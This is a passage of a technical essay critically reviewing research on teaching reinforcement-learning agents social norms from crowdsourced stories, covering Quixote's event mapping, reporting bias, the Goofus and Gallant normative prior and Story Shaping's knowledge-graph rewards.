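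Harrison and colleagues could tell that 0.7 was a good threshold because they had a hand-made mapping to compare it with, but a designer who has a hand-made mapping no longer needs the automatic one. Choosing the threshold in one world and applying it in another would be more useful, but the robbery experiment doesn't test that. Making the mapping by hand also isn't a very large job in a world of this size. With Li's count of 44 events, there are 44 × 97 = 4,268 pairs, and a person can dismiss nearly all of them at a glance.

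Deleting an event shortens the plots that contain it rather than rejecting them, and plots that differed only in that event become identical. This is how 350,000 plots can turn into 3. Harrison and colleagues see an advantage in the reduction, since a smaller tree is faster to learn, and they suggest that the method may scale better than the original number implies. That may be so, but at 0.8 the tree is small because the software failed to recognise most of the story.

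An event is kept only if it resembles an action that the designers built into the game. The game has no action for Sally's fear or her crying, so even a perfect matcher would leave them out of the reward, although they are the parts of these stories that show the robbery hurting someone.

### A test that is hard to fail

Harrison and colleagues call a policy consistent if its best sequence of actions corresponds to a plot used for training. All four agents trained on stories had consistent policies, and the two trained without stories did not. The researchers take this as evidence that Quixote steers behaviour towards the stories.

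However, "used for training" refers to the plots after the deletions. The agent at 0.8 only had to match one of three heavily shortened plots. It could not be penalized for leaving out the police, because none of those plots still included them.

Passing is also close to automatic. The agent moves through the tree only by performing an action that counts as a next event, so the rewarded events in any run form at least the beginning of some training plot. It can fail only by ending the robbery before it reaches the end of a branch. Unrewarded actions don't count against it either, since the agent at 0.7 passed despite bringing in the police without a matching event.

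Harrison and colleagues held the agents without stories to a stricter standard. They judged these agents assuming a perfect mapping, so a John who quietly empties the register failed, because in every story he deals with Sally or the police. If the threshold were so high that only the event "John leaves the bank" remained, the training set would be a single plot with one event, and the same behavior would be consistent with it.

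A fair comparison would have required scoring all six agents against the hand-matched plots. The agent at 0.8 might have passed, since some workers wrote robberies in which John gets away, but the agent at 0.6 probably would not have. Harrison and colleagues concede that the 0.6 agent's behaviour is only "technically consistent" and that most people would find it unnatural. In Pharmacy World they had asked online viewers to compare the agents, and a similar study here would have revealed the problem with the gun.

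The results do show that, with a correct mapping, rewards derived from crowdsourced stories led the agent to carry out a recognisable robbery, which the Pharmacy World trial could not show. At one of the three thresholds, the automatic mapping came close to the same result.

### Event extraction with language models

A designer in 2026 would probably use a large language model instead of building this pipeline. She could give it the 60 stories, ask it to list the events in them, and then ask which of the 97 actions counts as each event. The workers could write however they liked, because current models handle pronouns and long sentences well. The models can also tell who gave the bag to whom. ARM-FM works from task descriptions and uses no stories.

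The need for a threshold doesn't entirely disappear, however. If the designer asks for the best action for every event, the model has to name one even for "John sees Sally", which amounts to having no threshold. If she allows the answer "none", the model applies an implicit threshold, which the wording of her request can shift. If she asks for a confidence score, she has to choose a cutoff again.

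A better matcher should make the choice of threshold matter less. If true matches score near 1 and false ones near 0, almost any threshold will work, and a good language model may well achieve that with sentences this simple. Recognising events in images seems harder, judging by the closed drawer and window in the robot test of RM-VLM.

Some pairs will stay doubtful however good the model is. Suppose a story says that John threatened Sally. In Robbery World he could do that by pulling out the gun, by showing it to her, or arguably by firing it at someone else. A language model will pick one of these if asked, and the agent will be rewarded for that choice, but the sentence doesn't determine which action is meant. A designer who cares about the difference has to specify it herself.

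## What storytellers leave out

Even a perfect event mapping can only use events that somebody mentions. People leave out much of what happens on an ordinary errand, especially the rules they follow without thinking. Quixote rewards an event in proportion to the share of stories that contain it, so a duty that everyone fulfils but few people mention earns very little. A crime that nobody commits doesn't appear in the stories at all. Several methods can recover the missing events, but they work best when somebody already knows what to look for.

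### Reporting bias

In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) call the difference between how often things happen and how often people mention them reporting bias. Designers of software that learns common sense by reading often assumed that the more often a claim appears in text, the more likely it is to be true. Gordon and Van Durme checked this assumption against word counts from about a trillion words of web text, collected around 2006. "Murdered" appears 2,843,529 times and "breathed" only 725,034 times. Adding "inhaled" and "exhaled" brings the total for breathing to only about 1.9 million. The phrase "was late" is 15 times as common as "was on time".

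For crashes, they could compare the mentions with official figures for the United States.

| Vehicle | Crashes in 2006 | Mentions on the web | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | about 7,300 |

The last column is a rough calculation because the web pages also cover other years and countries, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. A program that assumed mentions reflect how often crashes happen would conclude that planes crash about twice as often as motorcycles.

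### Why people leave things out

Gordon and Van Durme trace the bias to two habits. First, speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more, which the philosopher Paul Grice called the maxim of quantity. People don't say "I paid for the book and then I owned it", because the second half follows from the first. Second, people talk about what they expect to interest others. The psychologist Jerome Bruner similarly argued that a story is worth telling because something departed from the usual script. By that standard, a trip to the pharmacy on which nothing goes wrong is hardly worth telling, which may be why researchers who want such stories pay for them.

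Gordon and Van Durme suggest an opposite tendency, that people will mention even unsurprising things if they care about them. A report on a forest fire, for example, gives the number of homes destroyed but leaves out the chipmunks. Harrison and Riedl relied on this tendency when they weighted events by how often they appear in stories. Both tendencies seem real, and they conflict over events that are important but completely routine, such as paying.

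### Duties and prohibitions

Storytellers can skip many everyday norms, such as waiting one's turn, because nearly everybody follows them and listeners assume it. Prohibitions are even harder to learn from stories, because obeying one produces no event to describe. A writer has no reason to mention that a customer buying medicine didn't steal it or set fire to the counter.

Writers do mention theft when it happens, and readers can infer the norm from such sentences. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. Similarly, "he left without paying" implies that customers normally pay.

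Quixote can't use this evidence. Its importance weights are never negative, so no story can raise an action's penalty above the standard 1. Adding a story about a shoplifter would put theft into the trajectory tree and reward it. To learn from bad behaviour, a system needs examples that somebody has marked as bad, like those in the children's comic *Goofus and Gallant*.

### A duty that 5% of stories mention

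Suppose that every customer at a pharmacy waits in line, but only 5% of the stories say so. Under the rule from Pharmacy World, waiting earns 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. To wait, the agent must first take one extra step to the back of the line, which costs 1. If there is no discounting and the rest of the errand is the same either way, the two choices differ as follows:

- Joining the line is worth −1 + 0.5 = −0.5.
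- Going straight to the counter is worth 0.

The agent jumps the queue. If every story had mentioned the line, joining it would have been worth −1 + 10 = 9, and the agent would have waited. The customers behave the same way in both cases, so the agent's choice depends on how often writers mention the line.

If an event appears in a share w of the stories and takes k extra unrewarded steps, the agent gains from it only when 10w > k. An event that takes one extra step must appear in more than 10% of the stories, and one that takes three must appear in more than 30%. An event that takes ten extra steps brings no gain even if it appears in every story.

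The designer could raise the base reward above 20, which would make the agent wait in line, but this would also raise the reward for anything else that appears in 5% of the stories, such as complaining about the weather. A higher base reward also wouldn't help with an event that no story mentions, because that event's weight is zero.

The rewards enforce prohibitions less reliably than they enforce queueing. The agent is penalized no more for stealing than for walking, so it avoids stealing only as long as the honest route earns more reward. That depends on storytellers having mentioned the honest steps.

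### Measured omission in everyday stories

The 5% figure is invented, but researchers have measured how much people leave out. For *InScript*, Modi, Anikina and colleagues (2017) collected 1,000 stories about ten ordinary activities, including taking a bath, shopping for groceries and flying. They asked writers to tell each story as if explaining the activity to a child, in at least 150 words, which should encourage detail. They kept 910 of the stories and labelled the events in them, using a template of event types for each activity.

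The average template has 19.2 event types, and the average story contains 10.1 of them. Some of the difference comes from optional events, such as adding bubble bath, rather than from omission. The templates also miss things that people rarely mention, because when Modi and colleagues extended them, they added a new event type only if it would appear in at least five stories. For example, one writer aired the bathroom after a bath, and that event was labeled "other".

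The flight stories contain the clearest example. More than a third of the writers mentioned fastening their seat belts, and none mentioned unfastening them, although passengers do both equally often. The template therefore has an event for fastening a seat belt but none for unfastening it.

Fastening a seat belt is also a safety rule, so this is close to a direct measure of how often people mention a norm. Most people left it out. Under Quixote's rule, fastening the belt would earn at least 3.3, enough to justify three extra steps. Unfastening it would earn nothing, but that is harmless because a passenger has to unfasten it to leave the seat. As in the deletion tests in Pharmacy World, an agent will perform an unmentioned event if it can't proceed otherwise, but it has no reason to perform one it can skip, such as waiting in line.

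### Asking writers for the steps

One remedy is to ask people for steps instead of a story. *DeScript* (Wanzare, Zarcone and colleagues, 2016) did this for 40 activities, with about 100 lists for each. A list for baking a cake includes items like "preheat oven" and "grease pan". For each of ten activities that also appear in InScript, experts took 50 lists and grouped the items that described the same event.

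They found about 18 events per activity, but the 500 lists contain 4,230 items, an average of 8.5 per list. So the lists seem to cover no more than the stories did, and perhaps less. The format may be partly responsible, since each list could have at most 16 items and workers earned 20 cents for a task that took just under three minutes on average.

In a separate exercise, Wanzare and colleagues had online workers match items from one list to another. In 9,508 of 31,125 cases (31%), a worker marked a gap in the other list where the missing step would normally happen. The researchers deliberately chose many hard-to-match items, so the share among ordinary items could well be lower.

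Different people leave out different steps, so combining many lists recovers events that a single list misses. Scheherazade's plot graphs already do this with stories. Combining stories adds the missing event to the tree, but its weight still depends on how many people mentioned it, and the agent would still earn 0.5 for queuing.

Specific requests work much better. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, had people write captions for the same 100 photographs under four sets of instructions. One set, taken from an older dataset, didn't specifically ask for negation, and 2 of the 100 captions said what was absent or not the case. Two other sets asked for the number and position of objects and produced more of both, but only 3 and 12 captions with a negation. When the instructions explicitly asked for negation, 52 captions included it. In another test, longer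 captions included more of what people already tended to mention, but little more of what they tended to leave out.

The result comes from captions rather than stories, but it is relevant to prohibitions, which are also about what doesn't happen. People will apparently state such things if asked, but the request has to name the kind of information needed. A designer who wants writers to confirm that nobody stole anything must first think of theft, and then she could write the rule herself.

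### Inferring missing events from other stories

Software can also use what some storytellers mention to fill gaps in what others wrote. *Reading Between the Lines* (Purdy and Riedl, 2016) gives the example of a person who says, "I went to the grocery store and then went back home." Most listeners understand that the speaker also went into the store and bought something. Purdy and Riedl's software draws such inferences from a plot graph. It matches each sentence of a story to an event in the graph, then looks for other events that could have happened between each pair of matched events.

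- If the graph says that an event must come before the later of the two, the software treats it as certain, unless an alternative could have taken its place.
- If no ordering connects the event to the earlier one, the software gives it high confidence.
- If the event follows from the earlier one, confidence falls with the distance between them in the graph.

The software applies the first of these rules that fits, then discards any event that can't occur together with something the story does mention.

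To test this, Purdy and Riedl generated 2,000 stories from plot graphs of a fast-food restaurant and a simplified bank robbery, and removed events at random. The software chose the right confidence level out of four for the missing events 74% of the time for the restaurant and 70% for the robbery, while guessing would be right 25% of the time. They determined the right level by generating every possible story from the same graph and counting. The software is therefore a good shortcut for the full count, running 60 to 100 times faster, but the test doesn't show whether the inferred events would have happened in real life.

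Purdy and Riedl wanted to answer questions about stories and did not use the results as rewards, but using them that way could make the agent wait in line. Suppose 3 of 60 stories mention waiting, and all three put it before paying. Under Scheherazade's coin-toss rule, three out of three gives a confidence of 0.875, which is above the robbery graph's cut-off of 0.75. The graph would then require waiting before paying. Unless the graph also marked waiting as optional, the software would add waiting to every story in which the customer pays. If the customer pays in all 60, the weight of waiting would rise from 0.05 to 1 and its reward to 10, so the agent would wait.

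Unfortunately, the same calculation applies to complaints about the weather. If three customers complain before paying, the software could infer that all 60 did, and the agent would earn 10 for complaining. The importance weight is really a product of two numbers:

w(e) = (how often e happens) × (how often people mention e when it happens).

The count alone doesn't show whether a weight of 0.05 belongs to a duty that everyone fulfils but few people mention or to a rare incident that everyone mentions when it happens. No inference from the graph can add unfastening a seat belt, because none of the writers mentioned it.

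### Asking a language model

A language model is trained on far more than 60 stories, so it may have learned about queues even if these writers never mention one. But its training text has the same bias. *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) used three models and raw counts from web text to estimate how often people do various things, then compared the estimates with real figures for the United States. The mismatch was measured as KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and larger the more they differ. It was 2.94 for the raw counts and higher for all three models, at 3.08 for RoBERTa and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2.

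All three models did worse than simply counting words. They were more accurate on some common actions, including blinking and eating, but they exaggerated rare events such as dying. Given a prompt about a man receiving a parking ticket, two versions of GPT-2 produced some continuations in which he was arrested.

Gordon and Van Durme suggested looking for sentences in which an expectation fails, like the one about the glass. Shwartz and Choi turned this into a test by having models score sentences of the form "X happened, but surprisingly Y did not". Adding such sentences made four of five models slightly worse at picking the more likely outcome. Shwartz and Choi attribute many of the errors to the models' poor handling of "not", which would be a serious weakness in a system that had to learn prohibitions.

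Those models are small by current standards, and size seems to help with some facts. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that language models typically exaggerated the bias in text about the colours of objects. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues tested much larger models, including GPT-3, in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022) and concluded that they can overcome certain types of reporting bias. Colours are a fairly easy case, though, and *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) still lists reporting bias as an obstacle to telling likely events from unlikely ones. None of these tests covers a model from the last few years.

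The evidence on models that combine images and text is newer and less encouraging. Kamath and colleagues tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits a picture. The versions differed in size and amount of training data, but the error rate on captions with a negation stayed at around 87% across them, which is worse than guessing. The best system they tested, OpenAI's o1, got 65% right, compared with 100% for people. Newer systems may well do better. The researchers also found that negation was rare in training data written partly by GPT-4, so having a model write the stories doesn't remove the bias by itself.

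A current chatbot would almost certainly include unfastening the seat belt if someone asked it for every step of a flight. It would also list stealing if someone asked what customers must not do. But somebody has to think of the question, as with human writers. A designer who gets her rule against theft this way is also taking it from the language model, and using the stories only to describe the errand.

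## Goofus and Gallant: judging actions by how they are described

*Goofus and Gallant* is a children's comic strip about two boys. Goofus always misbehaves and Gallant always behaves well, so every sentence about them is already labelled as good or bad behaviour. *Learning Norms from Stories* (Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2019) used the strip to train a classifier that rates a one-sentence description of an action as socially normal or not. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) calls this classifier a normative prior and uses its ratings to steer agents in three small text games, which are simulated worlds where observations and commands are in words. The method doesn't require matching story events to actions one by one, but every action needs a description. In one of the games, changing only the descriptions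 changed the agent's behaviour.

### How well the classifier transfers

Frazier and colleagues further trained language models, already trained on general text, on sentences from the comic. The best classifier, based on BERT, labelled 90.8% of unseen sentences correctly. Twenty people who did the same task agreed with the comic 81.8% of the time. The classifier may have picked up conventions of the comic that people ignore, so its higher score doesn't show that it is a better judge of conduct.

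An agent in a bank or a post office needs ratings for sentences unlike those in the comic. The researchers tested such ratings on sentences from *Plotto*, a handbook of story plots, and from science fiction summaries, all labeled by human raters.

| Source of sentences | Best accuracy, trained on the comic only | Best accuracy after further training on this source | Always giving the commoner label |
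|---|---|---|---|
| *Plotto* | 74.1% | 83.8% | about 74% |
| Science fiction | 73.1% | 87.4% | about 63% |

The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall. On *Plotto*, the classifier trained on the comic was right no more often than a program that gives every sentence the same label. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.34 with the human labels, so it had learned something, but not enough to rely on. The 73.1% for science fiction comes from a classifier based on another model, XLNet, and the BERT version reached only 65.0%.

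Al Nahian and colleagues cite transfer accuracies of 83% and 85% without further training, but the 2019 results reach that level only with further training. The classifier received no further training for the text games.

The classifier also rates one sentence at a time, so in the bakery, "he took the loaf" would get the same rating whether or not he had paid. Frazier and colleagues acknowledge that its norms are those of an American comic and suggest retraining it on other labelled stories to reflect other societies, but such stories are not common. *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (2025) has since extended the comic material to three datasets of images and text, and argues that value models trained on large crowdsourced collections often perform poorly in practice.

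### Where the descriptions came from

A text game has a short command for each action, such as "eat carrot". Al Nahian and colleagues worried that the phrasing of an action could determine its rating, and that they might bias the result if they wrote the phrases themselves, so they recruited 50 workers on Mechanical Turk. Each worker read about a place, a role and an action, then described how someone in that role would do it. For a shopper in a grocery aisle with the command "eat carrot", the sample answer is "He ate the carrot but it was gross."

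The researchers discarded incomplete answers and kept three randomly chosen descriptions of each action. Each time the agent acts, the game picks one of the three at random, regardless of the agent's earlier actions, and the classifier rates that description.

This reverses Quixote's event mapping. Someone can always write a sentence for an action, so nothing is deleted for lack of a match. But the writer can add things that never happened in the game. The description of "eat carrot", for example, includes a complaint that the carrot is gross, and the classifier rates that complaint along with the eating.

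### Three worlds with a conflict between task and conduct

In Playground World, the agent is a member of a sports team getting ready for a game. It has to collect its gear, put it on, attend the team meeting and go to the playground. It can also help its teammates or interrupt them, neither of which the task requires.

In Superhero World, the agent must find out about a bank robbery and stop it. It can do a favour for an informant or beat him, and it can persuade the robber to surrender or shoot him. The violent route is shorter, just as theft was the shorter route in Pharmacy World.

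Clerk World is a post office with ten forms scattered around it. The agent earns a small reward for each form it stamps and a larger one for finishing. It can also aid or ask the customers and a coworker, but each time it does, the game cancels the reward for a random form.

### Three ways to use the ratings

For each description, the classifier produces two scores, L_norm for normal and L_non for not normal. Either can be any real number. Al Nahian and colleagues tried three ways of combining them with R_env, the reward the game gives for the task:

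- GG-pos trains on R_env × L_norm.
- GG-mix trains on R_env × (L_norm − L_non).
- GG-shaped trains on R_env alone but changes how the agent chooses. The agent's network gives each available action a a score L(a), and a higher score makes the action more likely. GG-shaped replaces it with L(a) × (L_norm − L_non).

GG-shaped is a form of policy shaping, in which a second source of advice re-ranks the agent's options at every step without changing the reward. A baseline agent did not use the classifier. The researchers trained every agent five times in each world.

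All four agents learned to collect the full task reward in Playground World and Superhero World. The baseline usually took the violent route through the robbery, while GG-pos and GG-mix almost always took the peaceful one. GG-shaped favoured the peaceful route, but not consistently. In Playground World, the researchers counted about 40% of GG-pos's and GG-shaped's actions as normative.

That count is generous because it includes every available action that the task doesn't need and that doesn't make the agent fail. Read literally, this includes interrupting a teammate in Playground World and waiting around in Clerk World.

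The methods differed most clearly in Clerk World. The baseline scored highest on the task, and GG-pos and GG-mix helped almost nobody. GG-shaped helped much more, but reached only about 40% of the maximum observed score.

### Zero times any rating is zero

Al Nahian and colleagues suggest that GG-pos and GG-mix didn't help in Clerk World because the normative reward "added" to the task reward was too small to make up for the lost forms. But their formulas multiply the rewards instead of adding them. Suppose stamping a form earns 1, aiding a customer earns 0, and the classifier gives aiding an L_norm of 3. Under GG-pos, aiding is worth 0 × 3 = 0. It would still be worth 0 if L_norm were 3,000, and the agent loses a form by doing it.

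The right fix depends on which explanation is correct. If the rewards were added, a designer could give the classifier more weight until helping was worthwhile for the agent. Under the printed formulas, no weight would work, because neither GG-pos nor GG-mix can reward an act that the task doesn't already reward. They can still change which of two rewarded acts the agent prefers, which is enough in the robbery scenario.

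Playground World doesn't quite fit this account. Helping a teammate earns no reward there either, so under the formula GG-pos has no more incentive to help than the baseline does, yet GG-pos took far more of the optional actions. The program may have added the rewards instead of multiplying them, or the multiplication may have weakened the learning signal and left the agent acting more at random, but the published results don't show which explanation is right.

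GG-shaped avoids the zero because it acts on the choice itself. But multiplying has an odd effect here too, because a negative L(a) reverses the classifier's preference. Suppose the network gives both "help" and "interrupt" a score of −1, so that each has a 50% chance, and the classifier's difference is +2 for helping and −2 for interrupting. The new scores are −2 and +2, so the agent interrupts 98% of the time. If both had started at +1, it would have helped 98% of the time. Adding the classifier's difference to L(a) instead of multiplying would favour helping in either case. Training may keep such reversals rare, but the formula allows them.

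### Annoying the team, going south

The published ratings also give reason to doubt the classifier. They are averaged over the crowdsourced descriptions and normalised, so they show the direction of a rating but not the exact reward.

| Action | Normal | Not normal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 | +0.163 |
| ignore meeting | 0.320 | 0.190 | +0.130 |
| annoy teammates | 0.345 | 0.218 | +0.127 |
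| pay attention | 0.331 | 0.208 | +0.123 |
| aid | 0.360 | 0.250 | +0.110 |
| shoot robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 | +0.035 |
| prompt surrender | 0.309 | 0.294 | +0.015 |
| beat informant | 0.266 | 0.290 | −0.024 |
| go south | 0.279 | 0.365 | −0.086 |

Annoying one's teammates rates well above going south and slightly above paying attention. Shooting the robbers rates above getting them to surrender. But beating the informant gets a negative rating and asking him gets a positive one (+0.039), so the peaceful policies in Superhero World are probably due more to the informant half of the task.

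North, east and west also have negative averages, which offers a second explanation for GG-shaped's low score in Clerk World. A clerk has to walk around to find forms, so a method that discourages walking would lower its score without helping any customers. Al Nahian and colleagues attribute the low score to the reward given up by helping, but they also note that the drop in reward later in training did not come from an increase in normative actions.

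### The same world in other words

Al Nahian and colleagues tested the effect of wording directly. They split the descriptions into three sets, each with one description per action, and trained GG-mix on each set separately. The world, the task rewards and the classifier stayed the same.

With two of the sets, the agent in Superhero World strongly preferred peaceful actions. With the other set, it mixed peaceful and violent actions because the classifier's ratings of some descriptions were the opposite of the researchers' labels. The researchers conclude that the phrasing of the descriptions can significantly affect behaviour.

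This result could come from a poor classifier, which misreads sentences that people would understand, or from real differences between descriptions of the same act. In an invented example, "go south" might be described as "he walked out through the south door" or "he stormed out through the south door". Even a perfect classifier should rate the second sentence worse, although the agent made the same move. Better training would fix the misreading, but it would also make the ratings follow the wording more closely, including whatever the writer added.

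"Annoy teammates" looks like a misreading, and "go south" looks more like the effect of charged wording. Al Nahian and colleagues noticed that workers seldom used charged words where one might expect them, such as for shooting the robbers, but did add some to descriptions of neutral actions such as going, waiting and looking. To tell the two faults apart, people would have to rate the same sentences, which none of the three experiments asked them to do.

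### Do current models still shift with wording?

A modern language model would probably not rate annoying the team above paying attention. It is less clear whether its ratings would stay consistent when the same action is described differently. The fullest recent test is by van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and had one model rewrite them in various ways. Four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) then decided who was at fault.

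Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts. This is within the 4% to 13% of verdicts that changed when the models judged an unchanged post again. Retelling the conflict from a different point of view altered 24.3%. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and found that all kept the core conflict. The retellings also removed the forum's jargon, so point of view may not account for the whole effect.

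A designer could avoid some of this variation by writing every description in the third person, but she would still have to decide whether the third person gives the right verdicts. She would have to make the same decision about the format of the question, which also affects verdicts. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts on unedited posts, and moving the same instructions to another part of the prompt changed 22.5%. Four reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the format changed.

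All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be steadier. Results on a related effect are mixed. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) compared how often models chose a safe option when the prompt was worded in terms of lives saved or lives lost. The models could read extra information before choosing. Of the 18 combinations of model and amount of information, the wording still swayed choices in 10, the gap stayed within 10 percentage points in 2, and 6 were inconclusive. The paper cites Ge and colleagues (2026), who found reasoning models largely insensitive to this wording. Both results concern choices between risks and may not carry over to ratings of conduct.

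People's judgments can also change with wording. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), 15 people used a scale of 1 to 100 to rate the harm of prompts that were worded differently but had the same meaning. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points across two pairs of prompts, though the shift was statistically significant in only one of them. With so few people and prompts, the size of the shift is very uncertain.

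The wording of a question can change what doing nothing leads to. *OMIT the Action* (2026) asks a model whether a friend should put down an injured deer, and also whether to stop a friend who is about to do so. Both questions have the same possible outcomes, but inaction leads to a different one in each, so comparing the answers can reveal a preference for inaction itself. A normative prior with that preference would rate an agent's options differently depending on which one the game presents as a command.

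A rating that never changed would also be useless. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) tests for this opposite failure by making small wording changes that alter the meaning of a moral scenario. It predicts that these changes will shift people's ratings more than the models'. "He took the loaf before paying" and "he took the loaf after paying" differ by only one word, but a good rater has to notice the difference.

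## Story Shaping: comparing the graph of a story with the graph of a game world

The normative prior needs a written description of every action. *Story Shaping* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2023) avoids this requirement by converting both the story and the game into knowledge graphs. A knowledge graph is a set of triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (you, DRINK, coffee). One program builds a graph from a single short story, and another builds one from the text the agent reads as it plays. The agent earns extra reward when its graph gains a triple that the story's graph also contains. The agents picked up habits from their stories, and most judges noticed. But the graphs can match only if both programs use the same words, and the researchers supplied much of that vocabulary.

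### From a sentence to a reward

One of the test games is *9:05*, in which a man wakes up to a phone call telling him to go to work. He can leave at once, which wins the game, or wash, change and eat first. The example story is a single sentence about having a Pop-Tart and a shower before work.

Peng and colleagues build the story's graph with semantic role labelling, which identifies who did what to whom, and where. It also labels each verb with a frame from VerbAtlas, a database of verb meanings. The sentence "I drink coffee in the kitchen" becomes (you, DRINK, coffee) and (you, in, kitchen). The frame name also stands in for consequences the software doesn't infer, such as the coffee being gone.

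The agent builds its own graph as it plays. In *9:05* and two similar games, a language model answers a fixed set of questions about the current text, such as "Where am I?" and "What am I carrying?" Each question supplies the relation in a triple, and its answer supplies the object. In LIGHT, a fantasy role-playing game, the agent instead uses open information extraction, which extracts triples from sentences without a fixed list of relations.

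At each step, the agent's reward is

r′ = r + α·r_s + β·r_e

- r is the game's own score, which in training comes only from winning.
- r_s = n × ρ, where n is the number of newly added triples that are also in the story's graph, and ρ is a fixed payment for each.
- r_e is a bonus for exploration, meant to reward facts that the agent has not recorded before.
- α and β are scaling factors.

Suppose the story's graph contains both triples about coffee, and the agent is already in the kitchen. It drinks the coffee, so its graph gains (you, DRINK, coffee) and n = 1. The triple (you, in, kitchen) is also in both graphs, but it adds no reward at this step because it isn't new. With α = 1, ρ = 2 and no other rewards, r′ = 2.

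The story rewards must be large enough to justify the detour. Winning *9:05* gives a reward of 5, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the direct route takes 7 steps and the route with breakfast and a shower takes 16, the discounted reward for winning is 5 × 0.9⁶ = 2.66 on the direct route and 5 × 0.9¹⁵ = 1.03 on the longer one. If the two story rewards arrive at steps 3 and 8, each must exceed about 1.26, or the agent will get a higher return by skipping breakfast and the shower.

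Unlike Quixote, Story Shaping has only one story, so it can't weight events by how often people mention them. An agent would get the full reward for waiting in line even if the story mentioned it only once.

Rewarding the agent only for new triples also prevents the kind of loop that was possible at the bank door in Pharmacy World, at least for events that stay on record, such as drinking. Possessions are less clear, because dropping an object may remove a triple that picking it up again restores. Whether the agent could then get the reward twice depends on how the program defines "new".

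### Where the shared vocabulary comes from

Comparing triples serves as the event mapping. A story event counts as having happened if the agent's graph gains an identical triple, so two programs trained on different kinds of text must produce exactly the same subject, relation and object.

Even for the coffee, Peng and colleagues do not explain how an edge labelled DRINK gets into a graph built from questions such as "What am I carrying?" The answer can show that the agent has coffee, but not that it drank any. Perhaps the program converts the agent's command into a triple with the same frame name.

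The nouns match because the people who wrote the stories knew the games. The thief's story in LIGHT uses the game's own names for the "gold bars" in the "Hillside Manor" and the "small sack of gold" in the "Sermon Hall". The story for *9:05* likewise specifies a Pop-Tart, where a writer who had never seen the game would more likely have written "breakfast".

For LIGHT, the researchers also had ChatGPT write stories and convert them into triples. In the prompt, they list the rooms and the relevant characters and objects, and give the permitted forms of a triple. They tell ChatGPT to write "get" instead of "grab", to leave out any triple with the action "go", and to ignore actions that are only possible. These hand-specified instructions replace much of the matching of events to actions used in Pharmacy World.

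The resulting triples are not very promising. ChatGPT's story about an adventurer involves collecting weapons and treasure, but its eight triples only give the objects' locations, such as (sword, in, Armory), and are all true before the game begins. An agent trained on them as printed could earn the reward for the sword by walking into the Armory and seeing it there, without picking it up. Peng and colleagues present the triples as a demonstration of what ChatGPT can do, so they may not have trained an agent on them. One triple for the thief also has "Semon hall" instead of "Sermon hall". This could be a typo in the paper only, but if the triple used for training had the same misspelling, the agent would get no reward for it under exact matching.

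In *Thespian*, a later project, Cui, Peng and Riedl (2023) trained agents to play several characters and wrote the rewards by hand. They call this equivalent to Story Shaping "except the rewards are manual", and chose it to make the experiments more controlled. Each character had only a handful of events, so writing the rewards directly evidently took little work.

### What the graph leaves out

Peng and colleagues deliberately leave out the order of events, expecting the agent to discover by trial and error which orders the game allows. That works where the game enforces the order that matters. But one of their stories for *9:05* describes a refined man who showers and then puts on suitable clothes. An agent that gets dressed before showering, if the game allows it, will match the same triples.

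*Object Aligner* (2026), which used similarity scores to improve prompts for language models, shows how much rewarding order can matter. When the task was to put given items in order, prompts tuned with a reward that ignored order scored 0.387 on getting the sequence right, while prompts tuned with a reward for order scored 0.871. Rewarding order added little for travel itineraries, because the available flights and the number of days already determined the order. Good manners are often more like the item-ordering task, since nothing physically prevents a customer from going straight to the counter.

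A graph-based reward could keep the order of a story's events. *ChronoGraph* (2026) trains a model to describe a scene as a sequence of graphs, and aligns the predicted and correct sequences before comparing them so that one missing graph doesn't disrupt the rest of the comparison. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (2025) proposes a reward in which progress on a subgoal can't count for more than progress on the previous one. With either idea, the reward would again depend on something like the agent's place in Quixote's tree.

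The story's graph also loses negation, because it holds only positive relations. In the story for a game called See Doctor, the narrator catches a cold and drinks hot water, which doesn't help. The narrator then goes to the hospital, gets a prescription and buys medicine. The agent still gets a reward for drinking hot water, because the graph leaves out that it didn't help. In ChatGPT's story, the thief is supposed to avoid the Dungeon, but neither of the two triples drawn from that story includes the Dungeon.

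The graph also doesn't record why characters act. In another story, a thug wants revenge on a watchmaker who cheated him, finds him in the Sermon Hall, and hits him so hard that the watchmaker dies. The reward depends on hitting the watchmaker, and it would be the same if the watchmaker had never cheated anyone.

### Did the stories change behaviour?

Peng and colleagues compared agents with and without a story in three everyday games, running each agent 20 times. They also recruited 30 people to read pairs of transcripts and choose the transcript in each pair that showed more common sense and knowledge of social norms. The paper reports these choices as percentages, which correspond to the numbers of judges given below.

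| Game | Average steps, with / without story | Average "commonsense score", with / without story | Judges for story agent / baseline / tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:05 | 16.30 / 7.25 | 3.90 / 0.40 (of 4) | 7 / 1 / 3 |
| Shopping | 12.35 / 6.30 | 3.70 / 0.90 (of 4) | 8 / 1 / 3 |
| See Doctor | 19.15 / 14.30 | 6.70 / 0.70 (of 8) | 7 / 3 / 3 |

Both agents won every run of the first two games and 95% of the runs of See Doctor, so the stories didn't make them worse at winning.

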